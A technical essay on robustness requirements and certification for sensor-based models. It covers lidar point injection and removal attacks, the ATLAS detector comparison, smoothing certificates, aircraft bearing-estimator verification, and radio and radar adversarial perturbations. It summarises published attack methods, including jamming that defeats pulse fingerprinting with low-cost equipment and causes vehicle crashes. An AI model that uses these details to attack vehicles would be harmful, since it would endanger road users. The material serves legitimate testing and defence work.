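An L∞ budget compares each value with the one in the same position in the original list. If a file lists a point 10 m away and then a point 20 m away, swapping the two entries gives an L∞ change of at least 10 m, although nothing in the scene has moved. If an attacker adds a third point, the original has no value to compare it with. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) study an attacker who adds points and say that the limits on this attacker do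 not fit any existing norm-bounded formulation.

An engineer could still apply 8/255 to each measured distance. On a scale from 0 to 75 m, that would let every point move by up to 2.35 m, more than the width of most cars. Real range errors are far smaller. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) deliberately aimed radio waves at lidars and caused errors of up to 10 cm, less than 1/23 of that limit. Because a lidar calculates distance as half of a pulse's travel time multiplied by the speed of light, an error of 10 cm corresponds to a timing error of 0.67 nanoseconds, and one of 2.35 m to 15.7 nanoseconds.

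The 8/255 limit copied from image classifiers also depends on the lidar's maximum range. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) lists lidars with maximum ranges from 9 m to 300 m. The limit would be 28 cm for the shortest-range sensor and 9.4 m for the longest.

### Four ways to measure the change

**Per-point distance** limits how far each existing point may move. Guesmi and Shafique write the altered cloud as xᵢ + δᵢ, where xᵢ is a point and δᵢ is its displacement in three dimensions. Limiting the length of each δᵢ suits small range errors, but it is looser than necessary because it also allows sideways movement. A timing error can move a point only along its ray, the line from the sensor in the direction of the pulse.

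**A count of added or removed points** is like an L0 limit. It is easiest to define as the number of sensor rays that change. As *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* points out, a ray records at most one point, so an attacker who uses a laser can add points only along the lidar's own rays. (Some lidars can record a second reflection.) A lidar with 64 beams and 2,651 horizontal steps has a fixed grid of 169,664 rays per frame, and each added, moved or missing point changes one ray. A phantom point also hides any real point behind it, so adding 1,000 points can remove up to 1,000 real ones.

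**A set distance** compares two clouds without matching their points in advance. Let d(a, B) be the distance from a point a to the nearest point in cloud B. Two common measures are

Hausdorff distance = the larger of max d(a, B) over all a in A, and max d(b, A) over all b in B

Chamfer distance = average of d(a, B) over A + average of d(b, A) over B

Some versions of the Chamfer distance square each d. The two measures can rank the same changes in opposite orders, as these invented changes to a cloud of 100,000 points show:

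| Change | Points added or removed | Hausdorff distance | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every point moves by 10 cm | 0 | Up to 0.1 m | Up to 0.2 m |
| A phantom car of 60 points appears, each 5 m from the nearest real point | 60 | 5 m | 0.003 m |
| A real car's 200 points vanish, each 1 m from the nearest remaining point | 200 | 1 m | 0.002 m |
| One stray point appears 30 m from any other | 1 | 30 m | 0.0003 m |

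A Chamfer limit loose enough to allow ordinary range error would also allow dozens of phantom cars, but using a Hausdorff limit to exclude a phantom car would also exclude a single stray reflection. Jin and colleagues used the Hausdorff distance to look for radio frequencies that disturb a lidar, and measured a distance of 120 m near 1,200 MHz, where every point had disappeared. Neither the Chamfer nor the Hausdorff distance is defined for an empty cloud, so anyone who uses either in a test has to state what the software does when no points remain.

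**An angular sector** limits the directions in which the attacker can change the data. It suits laser attacks, which affect whatever the lidar scans during part of its rotation. A sector widens with distance, so a 10° sector spans 3.5 m at a distance of 20 m and 19 m at 110 m. On the grid above, a 20° sector contains about 9,400 rays.

### How many points attackers can add

A real car 5 to 8 m ahead returns about 2,000 points across 15°, far more than early attackers could produce. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes blind attempts to fool Baidu's Apollo driving software by replaying false laser reflections at a lidar, none of which made the software detect an obstacle. Optimizing the positions of the false points made the attack work, and Sun and colleagues report that as few as 60 points within 8° could then deceive the software.

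Sun and colleagues investigated why so few points were enough by moving the points of 100 partly hidden cars to an empty space just in front of the vehicle. Three detectors still reported every one as a car, and in 99.5% of cases their confidence changed by less than 10%. The same happened with the sparse points of 100 cars more than 30 m away. A real car that close would return many more points, but the detectors had not learned to require them. An attacker can therefore copy the points of a hidden or distant car without knowing anything about the detector. In simulated attacks on recorded street scenes, more than 60 such points fooled each detector over 80% of the time.

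Attackers have since become able to add many more points:

| Study | Energy | Points added | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Laser | Up to 200 | Within 10°, Velodyne VLP-16 lidar |
| *PLA-LiDAR* (2023) | Laser | Up to 4,200 | Range of up to 15 m |
| Jin and colleagues | Radio waves | More than 16,000 | VLP-16 |
| Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025) | Laser | At least 1,000 | Target driving at 60 km/h |

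Later papers do not always agree on these figures. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) credit the 2020 study by Sun and colleagues with 140 added points, but Sun and colleagues say they could reliably add up to 200. The figure of 4,200 for *PLA-LiDAR* also comes from Zhang and colleagues. Jin and colleagues put the best earlier laser attack below 3,000 points on a VLP-16 at the rotation speed they used. An engineer who sets a limit on added points should therefore record the lidar model and rotation speed with it.

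Adding more points may also defeat a defence that worked against fewer. Sun and colleagues built a check called CARLO, which uses the fact that a solid car blocks laser pulses. CARLO rejects the detection of a car if many pulses seem to have passed through it. This cut the average attack success rate from around 80% to 5.5% against attackers limited to 200 points. An attacker who can place 4,200 points has enough to cover the visible surface of a nearby car, and the 200-point result does not show whether CARLO would reject the fake car.

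### Removing points from newer lidars

Many newer lidars randomly vary the timing of their pulses. According to Sato and colleagues, this prevents laser injection, because the attacker has to know exactly where the lidar is about to scan. The figure of 1,000 or more points at 60 km/h therefore applies to older lidars.

Removing points takes less precision. An attacker can send false reflections that appear to come from very close to the sensor, where the lidar discards them. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) assumed an attacker who could do this across 45°. In tests with a moving vehicle, they removed 90% of a target's points with a success rate of 92.7%. Sato and colleagues list that study's maximum speed as 5 km/h and its maximum range as 10 m. Radio waves can also remove points. Jin and colleagues used them to hide an object from 5 m away without aiming precisely.

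In high-frequency removal, the attacker fires so many strong pulses that the lidar registers one of them instead of the real reflection and records a random distance. The attacker doesn't need any knowledge of the scan. Sato and colleagues mounted the laser on a motor that followed the target lidar from 110 m away. Against a car driving at 60 km/h on a straight, flat road, the attack hid an object at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away, roughly its braking distance. At that speed, the car travels from 110 m to 20 m in 5.4 seconds.

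Some newer lidars resist this with pulse fingerprinting. They appear to send pulses in pairs and accept a reflection only if the gap between the two is right. In an ideal case, the chance that attack pulses spaced T_A apart match the gap is

min(1, T_α / T_A)

where T_α is the timing error that the lidar tolerates. If T_α were 20 nanoseconds, pulses 1,000 nanoseconds apart would match 2% of the time, and pulses 20 nanoseconds apart would always match. Firing that fast overheats the laser and weakens it. Sato and colleagues avoided this by firing only while the lidar scanned the target. A laser that covers only 20° horizontally and vertically can rest for 97% of the scan, so they could fire more than 25 times as fast.

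In stationary tests on three lidars with fingerprinting, this adaptive attack removed over 96% of the points in an area 20° wide and 16° high. In driving tests it succeeded every time until the car was 40 m away. The main equipment cost about $2,300, not counting a laptop and more expensive laboratory instruments. The researchers then tested their attacks on a vehicle controlled by the driving software Autoware. The vehicle failed to detect a mock car ahead and crashed into it.

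### ATLAS: nine detectors under simulated attack

Zhang and colleagues built ATLAS to compare how current detectors handle added and missing points. It simulates attacks on recordings of real drives from the Waymo Open Dataset. They altered each of 195 recordings, all about 20 seconds long, in 12 ways, which produced more than 460,000 point clouds. In each altered recording, the attack switches on and off every 32 frames (3.2 seconds).

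To inject phantom cars, they copied the points of real cars and placed them 15 to 20 m ahead of the attacked vehicle, up to 3 m to either side. Each phantom had 100–200, 300–500 or 500–1,000 points. It either moved with the attacked vehicle or stayed at a fixed place on the road as the vehicle approached. The software removed any real points that the phantom would hide, and any phantom points behind a real object.

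For removal, they followed a real car and deleted points from a sector 16° high and 10° to 60° wide, centred on the car. The share of points deleted came from the hardware tests by Sato and colleagues.

An injection succeeded if the detector drew a box that overlapped the phantom's true box by at least 70%, measured as their shared volume divided by their combined volume. A removal succeeded if no box overlapped the real car's box by that much. Injection succeeded in 7% to 54% of cases across all settings, or 10% to 54% with the largest phantoms, and removal succeeded in 50% to 100%. Averaging each detector's six injection results and six removal results gives:

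| Detector | Frames used | Accuracy without attack (mAP) | Average injection success | Average removal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 18.5% | 89.2% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 19.5% | 88.0% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 21.3% | 86.8% |
| LoGoNet (camera and lidar) | 1 | 68.6 | 21.5% | 84.3% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 24.8% | 85.2% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 27.0% | 75.8% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 30.5% | 74.3% |
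| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 31.7% | 71.0% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 35.0% | 73.8% |

The better a detector resisted removal, the more vulnerable it tended to be to injection. Zhang and colleagues ranked the detectors on each attack and found that one ranking accounted for 87% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.87). They conclude that better performance without an attack brings more vulnerability to injection, but the number of frames also seems to matter. DSVT is more accurate than CenterPoint-4f, yet injection succeeded against it less often. The closest comparison is between CenterPoint and CenterPoint-4f, which are the same detector with one frame and with four. Using four frames lowered removal success by 13 percentage points and raised injection success by 8.5.

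Training may explain part of the pattern. Developers often give a detector more examples by pasting the points of recorded cars into other scenes, and those pasted cars resemble phantoms. To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues added a memory of occupied space to PHiM, which made it more accurate. Removal then succeeded slightly less often, while injection succeeded more often in five of the six settings. They take this as support for the training explanation, but the evidence is indirect because they did not compare detectors trained with and without pasted cars.

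The overlap rule is another possible explanation. A box of the right size that is 0.8 m too far forward along a 4.5 m car overlaps the true box by slightly less than 70%. ATLAS counts such a box as a failed injection if the car is a phantom, although the vehicle might still brake for it, and as a successful removal if the car is real, although the detector has found it. A detector that places its boxes more precisely would therefore tend to seem more robust to removal and less robust to injection, even if it detected the same objects. Reporting the results at several overlap thresholds would show how much the rule affects them.

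### One number does not order the attacks

Wider sectors did not always make removal more successful:

| Sector width | Points deleted in the sector | Lowest and highest removal success | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 97% | 68–90% | 80% |
| 20° | 100% | 94–100% | 99% |
| 30° | 99% | 79–97% | 89% |
| 40° | 98% | 79–97% | 89% |
| 50° | 90% | 51–77% | 65% |
| 60° | 90% | 50–77% | 64% |

The likely reason is that the simulated attacker deletes a smaller share of points from the widest sectors. If a car returns 200 points, deleting 90% still leaves the detector about 20, while deleting all of them leaves none. A requirement that covers only the widest sector would omit the attack that worked best. The requirement should state both the sector width and the share of points removed, and the tester should also try narrower sectors.

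Adding more points does not always make an injection attack more successful either. Against all nine detectors, a phantom of 300–500 points at a fixed place on the road succeeded more often than one of 500–1,000 points that moved with the vehicle. Against LoGoNet, the success rates were 36% and 12%.

Distance and the definition of success also affect the success rate. In ATLAS, phantoms of 100–200 points succeeded in at most 23% of cases, whereas Sun and colleagues achieved a success rate above 80% with fewer points. They placed the phantom at 5 to 8 m, used older detectors, and counted any sufficiently confident detection at the target location as a success.

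The hardest injection setting in ATLAS also allows only 1,000 points, less than a quarter of the 4,200 attributed to *PLA-LiDAR* and a sixteenth of what Jin and colleagues achieved. For phantoms fixed to the road, attacks succeeded more often against every detector at the largest size than at the smallest, so 54% is unlikely to be the maximum. A supplier whose lidar is open to these attacks should extend the test to larger phantoms.

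Average accuracy can barely change even when an injection succeeds. When the largest phantoms were fixed to the road, MSF-8f detected 54% of them, but its mAP fell only from 74.4 to 74.1. A supplier who reported only mAP under attack could describe the detector as almost unaffected. Raising the confidence threshold would not solve the problem, because for most detectors and settings at least a fifth of the detected phantoms had a confidence above 0.7.

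Longer attacks are more effective against detectors that use several frames. With a 40° removal sector, the success rate against CenterPoint-4f was about 47% after one attacked frame and about 90% after four. It fell to about 15% as soon as a normal frame arrived, although three of the four frames in use were still altered. A test that attacks only one frame would understate the danger from an attacker who can keep the laser on target for seconds.

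The removal figures apply only to frames in which the simulated laser fired. Real equipment sometimes misses the lidar's pulse and does not fire, so the success rate over a whole drive would be lower. Zhang and colleagues did not test the detectors against physical attacks, and they acknowledge that their ranking still needs to be confirmed on hardware.

### Certificates for moved and changed points

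Certificates for point clouds can cover small movements of every point, changes to a limited number of points, or a rotation or shift of a whole object. A certificate for one of these kinds of change does not extend to the others.

Randomized smoothing can cover small movements if the supplier adds random noise to every coordinate. With 10,000 noisy copies, the largest certified L2 distance is again 3.2σ. Moving 1,000 points by 10 cm each gives an L2 distance of 0.1 × √1,000 = 3.2 m, so certifying it requires a σ of about 1 m, enough to scramble the shape of a car. With a σ of 10 cm, the certificate covers moving every point by 1 cm, a tenth of the range error that Jin and colleagues caused. The certificate doesn't cover added or missing points, because the number of coordinates has to stay the same.

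A vote over random subsets can cover added and missing points. The supplier draws k rays at random from the n rays in a frame, allowing repeats, and asks the model whether a car is at a given place. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the majority answer. If an attacker changes m rays, the chance that a subset contains none of them is (1 − m/n)^k. Only the other subsets can give a different answer, so a majority with a true share of at least p survives as long as

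1 − (1 − m/n)^k < p − 1/2

For a unanimous vote of 10,000 subsets at an α of 0.001, p is 0.99931. On the grid of 169,664 rays, the largest usable subsets are:

| Changed rays to certify | Largest subset | Average number of rays left from a car with 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,955 | 23 |
| 200 | 586 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 117 | 1.4 |
| 4,200 | 27 | 0.3 |

A model might recognise a nearby car from 23 points, so a certificate against the 60-point attack of 2019 is conceivable. For a certificate against 1,000 changed rays, the average subset contains only one or two points from the car, too few to show its shape. The vote also needs thousands of model runs per frame, and the lidar in the Waymo recordings produces ten frames a second.

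Better mathematics could improve on this vote, but it could not certify a model against every attack that attackers have been shown able to carry out. If the attacker deletes all of a car's points, the cloud can be identical to one from an empty road, and a model that receives only that cloud must give the same answer for both. An attacker who can add 4,200 points could likewise reproduce all 2,000 points of a real car.

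A lidar records how the returning light varies over time but normally keeps only the strongest peak, so some evidence of the missing points remains in the full recording. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) uses that recording to separate attack pulses from real reflections. Many newer lidars fire several lasers at once. The attacker's wide beam produces the same pulses in all the receivers, whereas real reflections differ between them. The method restored 92% of hidden vehicles in stationary tests and 73% in driving tests. These are test results rather than certified limits, and the method works only on a lidar that gives access to the full recording.

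### Rotations and shifted objects

Rotating a point cloud by 1° around the sensor moves a point 10 m away by 17 cm and one 75 m away by 1.3 m, so a per-point limit would have to vary with distance. Smoothing over the angle, as with a gain change, avoids this. With a σ of 5°, a unanimous vote of 10,000 randomly rotated copies certifies rotations of up to 16°. This helps if the sensor is mounted slightly crooked, but it doesn't protect against a laser that adds or removes points.

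A certificate for moving an object's points also differs from one for moving the object. If a car moves closer, the lidar hits it with more pulses, and if it turns, the lidar records a different side. The verifier would need a model of the lidar to calculate the new points. Without one, a detector could even earn a certificate because of a weakness. The detectors tested by Sun and colleagues hardly changed their confidence when a distant car's sparse points moved to a few metres ahead, and this stability allowed the phantom attacks to succeed.

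### Certificates for a camera and a lidar together

Adding a camera gives the verifier a second input with its own units. If the supplier smooths both, with noise σ_c on the image and σ_l on the lidar coordinates, the certificate covers every pair of changes with L2 sizes c and l that satisfies

(c/σ_c)² + (l/σ_l)² < Φ⁻¹(p)²

The two changes therefore count toward one limit. An attacker who uses 60% of the lidar radius can still use 80% of the image radius. With a σ_l of 10 cm, the lidar radius is at most 32 cm, so this certificate does not cover a phantom car either. A certificate for a shifted or rotated object would have to cover consistent changes to the image and the point cloud, since both sensors observe the same object.

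The rule a product uses to combine camera and lidar detections can guarantee protection against one type of lidar attack, of any size, provided the camera is right. If the product reports an object whenever either sensor detects one, an attacker who removes lidar points cannot hide a car that the camera has found, but a phantom object in the lidar data causes a false alarm. If the product requires both sensors to agree, it ignores a phantom that appears only in the lidar data, but removing the lidar points hides the car.

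Many fusion detectors follow neither rule. LoGoNet uses the image to enrich the lidar data but does not explicitly check that the two agree. In ATLAS, where the attacker left the camera untouched, LoGoNet detected up to 37% of phantoms and missed every target in the 20° removal test. A buyer should therefore ask how the product resolves disagreements between its sensors. With a third sensor, such as radar, a two-out-of-three vote could withstand both injection and removal, as long as the attacker can reach only the lidar and the other two sensors are right.

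## Vibration, radar and radio: limits tied to measured noise and power

A perturbation budget fits best when a model receives a fixed list of readings and an engineer knows how far each one can be wrong. An accelerometer bolted to a bearing housing nearly meets these conditions. If its calibration error is at most 0.1 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity, a reading of 2.0 g means the true value is between 1.9 and 2.1 g, and a verifier can use that range directly. When sensors have different maximum errors, the norm ball becomes a box with sides of different lengths, and bound propagation works on it just as well.

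Cofer (2023), of the supplier Collins Aerospace, argues in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that aircraft makers can already make progress with networks that take a few scalar readings, each with a known minimum and maximum. Cofer expects image networks to remain a problem wherever aviation demands the highest assurance.

### A network that estimates bearing life

In April 2023, Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a study of how to prove properties of neural networks. Their example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the estimate supports maintenance on the ground. Such networks take as input measurements from several sensors at successive times, and sometimes the flight phase, mission and environment.

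The output is a number instead of a label, so a requirement needs a tolerance for the output as well as the input. Let f(x) be the estimated life for a recorded input x. Three useful properties are:

- Stability: if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δᵢ for every reading i, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ Δ.
- Monotonicity: if x′ differs from x only in having higher values of a reading that rises with wear, then f(x′) ≤ f(x).
- If-then: if aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every reading i, then c ≤ f(x) ≤ d.

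δᵢ is the largest error in reading i, and Δ is the largest change in the estimate that the maintenance plan can tolerate. A network that always outputs "500 hours" would pass the first two tests but fail the third if the ranges describe a badly worn bearing and d is below 500.

Ideally these properties would hold for every input, but checking monotonicity everywhere means comparing two unknown inputs, so the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network at once. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) avoid this by checking each property around the points of a test dataset. At a test point, f(x) is a known number, and the property reduces to linear constraints that an existing verifier accepts. They combine a method that calculates output ranges with simulations that search for counterexamples.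 They leave to future work how well the results at test points represent the network's behaviour elsewhere.

### The bearing estimator in the verification competition

In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) offered the estimator as a test problem for verifiers, and VNN-COMP has used it since 2022. The estimator comes in three sizes. A script builds the problems around random points from the test data. The stability problems change between 2 and 16 readings by 5% to 40%, and the monotonicity problems use shifts of 5% to 20%. The benchmark's description does not link these percentages to any sensor's measured error, so they were probably chosen to vary the difficulty.

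In 2026 the set contained 62 problems. Ladner and colleagues report that the property held in 45 and failed in 17:

| Verifier | Proofs found | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and five others | 45 | 17 |
| CORA | 45 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1 | 17 |

These totals combine all three kinds of property and all sizes of shift. A failure when 16 readings are wrong by 40% may be harmless, whereas a failure at 5% could affect ordinary maintenance. Suppliers who report such results should list the failures by property and size.

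EASA concludes in its summary of the 2023 study that verification tools need to scale better before engineers can apply them to larger models. Scaling no longer seems to be an obstacle for the bearing problems. The competition allows at most six hours for a whole set, or less than six minutes per problem on average, and seven tools solved every problem within the limit. One of them, nnenum, ran on a machine without a graphics processor.

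The problems are easier than the network's size suggests. If only 16 of 400 readings can change, the other 384 are constants, and the inputs to many ReLU units can have only one sign. Allowing more readings to change, or widening their ranges, leaves more units whose inputs could have either sign, and run time can grow exponentially with the number of such units. A requirement that allows all 400 readings to be wrong at once could therefore take far longer to prove, and the competition's results don't cover it.

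### Errors that move together and sensors that fail

The stability guarantee concerns sensor error because its limits, 5% and 16 readings, describe how inaccurate a working sensor can be. Someone who edits the stored readings, or plays a tone at the accelerometer's resonant frequency, has no reason to stay within those limits.

A more ordinary problem is an error that shifts many readings at once. Suppose a network takes 40 successive readings from each of ten sensors. If one sensor's mounting works loose, all 40 of its readings may shift in the same direction. A proof that allows each of the 400 readings to be wrong by up to δ covers this shift if it is no larger than δ. A proof that allows only 16 readings to change does not cover it, even if the shift is tiny.

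An engineer can also go wrong by assuming that errors average out. If n readings each have an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, their average has an error of

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With 40 readings and a σ of 0.05 g, the standard deviation of the average is 0.008 g for independent errors and 0.05 g for identical errors. A correlation of 0.1 between errors more than doubles the first figure, to 0.018 g. A limit based on independent noise would be too small for a sensor with correlated errors, so the engineer should measure the correlation in a long recording.

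A failed sensor can produce a much larger change. If a reading drops from 2 g to zero, the change is 100%, which is outside the 40% limit. A sensor that sticks at its last good value is harder to notice, because its error starts at zero and grows as the bearing wears until it exceeds the limit.

The requirement can treat sensor failure as a separate property. The verifier lets all 40 readings from one sensor take any value in the sensor's range, keeps the other 360 at their recorded values, and repeats this for each of the ten sensors. If the estimate depends heavily on one sensor, the property can't be proved for that sensor. The supplier would then have to add a second sensor, or a check that detects the failure and withholds the estimate.

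### A percentage or an absolute limit

Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, uses a limit of 5% of each input. The model is a research prototype for aircraft maintenance that predicts 81 stresses from 216 loads. Each predicted stress must stay between a lower bound lⱼ and an upper bound uⱼ, which gives the condition

the largest value of fⱼ(z) − uⱼ or lⱼ − fⱼ(z), over all outputs j and all inputs z within 5% of x, must not exceed zero

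About 45% of the 1,000 test points failed. The PGD attack found every failure, so few points were left for the slow exact solver after the attack and bound propagation had run. Most outputs were stable, but about 40% caused problems. For five of the problem outputs, Ducoffe trained separate models with bound propagation in the training, which lowered the attack's success rate by 5–10%.

A failure rate of 45% sounds alarming, but it is only as meaningful as the 5%. Sensor errors often have a fixed part, from noise and offset, and a part proportional to the reading, from a gain error. Suppose an accelerometer has a fixed error of up to 0.02 g and a gain error of up to 2%. The table compares its real error with two simpler limits:

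| Reading | Real error (0.02 g + 2%) | Limit of 5% | Fixed limit of 0.1 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 g | 0.02 g | 0 g | 0.1 g |
| 0.1 g | 0.022 g | 0.005 g | 0.1 g |
| 1 g | 0.04 g | 0.05 g | 0.1 g |
| 10 g | 0.22 g | 0.5 g | 0.1 g |

The percentage limit allows no error when the reading is zero, and more than twice the real error at 10 g. The fixed limit allows too much error at zero and too little at 10 g. Neither simplification is necessary, because the limit 0.02 + 0.02|x| gives each reading a lowest and highest value, which is all a verifier needs.

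The size of a percentage tolerance also depends on where the scale starts. At 20 °C, a 5% tolerance is 1 °C, but the same temperature is 293 K, and 5% of that is 14.7 K. Similarly, if software subtracts the average from each reading, an average reading becomes zero and so does its tolerance. A requirement that uses a percentage should therefore apply it to the sensor's physical reading before preprocessing, on a scale with a true zero.

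### Radio power ratios

For radio, a limit on power is more useful than a limit on each sample, because an engineer can calculate received power from a transmitter's output and distance. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, introduced two ratios:

PNR = perturbation power / noise power

PSR = perturbation power / signal power

In decibels, where a power ratio r is 10·log₁₀(r), they are related by

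PNR = PSR + SNR

The SNR here is the ratio of the signal to the receiver's noise. The audio studies used SNR to mean the ratio of the signal to the perturbation, which in decibels is the PSR with its sign reversed. The audio attacks at an SNR of 27 dB therefore had a PSR of −27 dB.

Suppose a receiver listens at 2,400 MHz with a bandwidth of 1 MHz. Its noise is −108 dBm, where dBm means decibels relative to one milliwatt. This allows 6 dB for the receiver's own electronics. In open air, with simple antennas that favour no direction, a signal loses

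20·log₁₀(distance in km) + 20·log₁₀(frequency in MHz) + 32.4 dB

| | Genuine transmitter | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitted power | 100 mW (20 dBm) | 0.1 mW (−10 dBm) |
| Distance | 8 km | 2 km |
| Loss on the way | 118 dB | 106 dB |
| Received power | −98 dBm | −116 dBm |

The SNR is −98 − (−108) = 10 dB. The PSR is −116 − (−98) = −18 dB, so the PNR is −8 dB. If the attacker moves from 2 km to 500 m, the received perturbation rises by 12 dB and the PNR becomes +4 dB. As in the hospital example, the limit depends on how close the attacker can get. The engineer should check the limit on site because buildings and directional antennas change the losses.

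A verifier needs the limit as a distance. For a recording of d values with noise of standard deviation σ, the L2 size of the perturbation is

σ × √d × 10^(PNR/20)

With 256 values, a PNR of −8 dB gives a radius of 6.4σ. Certifying this radius by randomized smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies requires added noise of at least 2σ, which would lower the SNR from 10 to 3 dB. At a PNR of 0 dB, the radius is 16σ, the required noise is 5σ, and the SNR falls to about −4 dB. The supplier would need a classifier that gives the same answer on every copy at that noise level.

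### Attacks below the noise

Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation nearly imperceptible to the receiver if it has no more power than the noise. They tested this limit on a public collection of 220,000 simulated recordings with 11 kinds of modulation. For each recording, their attack finds a direction towards each class, searches along it for the smallest step that changes the label, and uses the smallest of these steps. When the perturbation was about as strong as the noise, the network mislabelled every recording at all three signal-to-noise ratios tested. Perturbations with a tenth of the noise power or less still lowered accuracy considerably.

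The harm varies with the type of signal. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* tested an FGSM-like attack on an undefended network and on one that its developers had trained with added noise and softened labels. The defended network could also reject a signal. Some of the accuracies in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024) were:

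| Modulation | Undefended, PNR −10 dB | Defended, PNR −10 dB | Undefended, PNR 0 dB | Defended, PNR 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPSK | 1.9% | 31.0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| 8PSK | 1.2% | 54.4% | 0% | 5.9% |
| AM-SSB | 16.5% | 98.5% | 0.1% | 59.2% |
| PAM4 | 86.3% | 82.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% |
| Average of all nine types listed | 42.7% | 73.8% | 6.8% | 31.9% |

QPSK and 8PSK encode bits in the phase of the wave, and PAM4 in its amplitude. At a perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) of −10 dB, the defended network averages 73.8% accuracy but recognises fewer than a third of QPSK signals, so the average is of little use to a buyer whose system relies on QPSK.

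Copying 8/255 would also give a different test at each SNR. If software scales every recording to an RMS level of 1, changing each value by 8/255 gives a PSR of −30 dB. The perturbation is then 20 dB below the noise when the SNR is 10 dB, and as strong as the noise when the SNR is 30 dB. *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition* (2021) also uses a small L∞ limit because, as in RobustBench, the change should not alter the true label.

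### What the channel and timing change

A perturbation computed on a stored recording is fitted to everything in it, including the receiver's internal noise, which an attacker using a separate transmitter can't know. Sadeghi and Larsson acknowledge that their strongest attack assumes the attacker knows the exact input and the model, and has perfect timing.

The radio channel, meaning everything that happens to a wave between transmitter and receiver, also alters the perturbation. In the simplest case it weakens the perturbation and shifts its phase by an angle φ, so that only a share cos φ of the remaining amplitude points in the intended direction. That share is half at 60° and zero at 90°, and at 180° the perturbation pushes the classifier towards the right answer. At 2,400 MHz the wavelength is 12.5 cm, so moving the transmitter about 3 cm nearer or further away shifts the phase by 90°.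 *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020) therefore compares attackers who know the channel exactly with attackers who know less about it.

Timing errors are just as easy to make. If the receiver takes a million samples a second, an extra 300 m of path length delays the perturbation by one sample. A recording of 128 samples lasts 128 microseconds, so an attacker who has to receive the signal before computing the perturbation will usually be too late.

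Sadeghi and Larsson avoid much of this with a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many signals. They collect the most harmful directions for a set of recordings and calculate the direction these have most in common. At a PSR of −10 dB, the pattern halved the network's accuracy. It worked almost as well when they computed it on a different network and shifted it by a random number of samples.

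But universal patterns may be more sensitive to noise. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes tests in which the researchers added noise after computing the perturbation. As the noise increased, the universal patterns eventually did no more harm than noise alone, while PGD perturbations fitted to each signal still worked at the highest noise levels.

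The right test therefore depends on the attacker. Someone hiding the modulation of their own transmitter knows the signal and can fit the perturbation to it. Someone operating a separate jammer will more often need a universal pattern. For a jammer, the tester should apply random phases and delays to the perturbation, then add receiver noise that was not used to design the attack. Without these steps, the result applies to an attacker who can write directly to the classifier's input.

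### Radar: samples, maps and points

A typical car radar transmits chirps, waves whose frequency rises steadily, and mixes each echo with the outgoing wave. In the resulting raw samples, a more distant object produces a higher frequency. Two Fourier transforms turn the samples from many chirps into a range-Doppler map, a grid with distance along one side and speed along the other. A detector then keeps the cells that stand out from their surroundings and reports them as points.

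Published attacks on radar act at different stages. Khan and colleagues list MadRadar, which transmits false signals at car radars, and TileMask, which uses passive reflectors in the scene. An attack in a 2025 study from the same list targets classifiers that receive radar points. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) alters the radar observation just before the perception software processes it. Success rates from these studies are not comparable, because an attacker who changes the points directly does not have to produce them with radio waves.

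*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) sets an L∞ limit on an attack against networks that classify raw radar signals. The attacker does not know the target network, so the method computes the perturbation on a substitute. It also allows for distortion on the way to the receiver. The paper limits the perturbation because a transmitter's digital-to-analogue converter has a limited range and because a strong perturbation could set off the receiver's alarms. The limit, ε, is meant to be small enough to hide the perturbation in the rounding noise and clutter, the unwanted echoes from ground and buildings.

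These reasons lead to very different limits. The converter's range limits every sample, which suits L∞, but for a 12-bit converter a full-strength tone is about 74 dB above the rounding noise. Clutter can be anywhere between those two levels, depending on the site. Whoever writes a requirement would have to choose one of these levels and measure it.

Hiding in the noise of the raw samples also fails to keep a false echo out of the map. Suppose the radar takes 256 samples from each of 128 chirps, or 32,768 in all. The Fourier transforms gather a steady false echo into one cell but spread random noise over all of them, which improves the echo's strength relative to the noise by

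10·log₁₀(32,768) = 45 dB

A false echo 30 dB below the noise in each sample is therefore 15 dB above the noise in the map, where a detector could easily report it as an object. An L∞ limit that looks negligible in the samples thus permits a phantom object in the map. A suitably scaled Fourier transform preserves L2 size, so an L2 limit is easier to carry over from the samples to the map.

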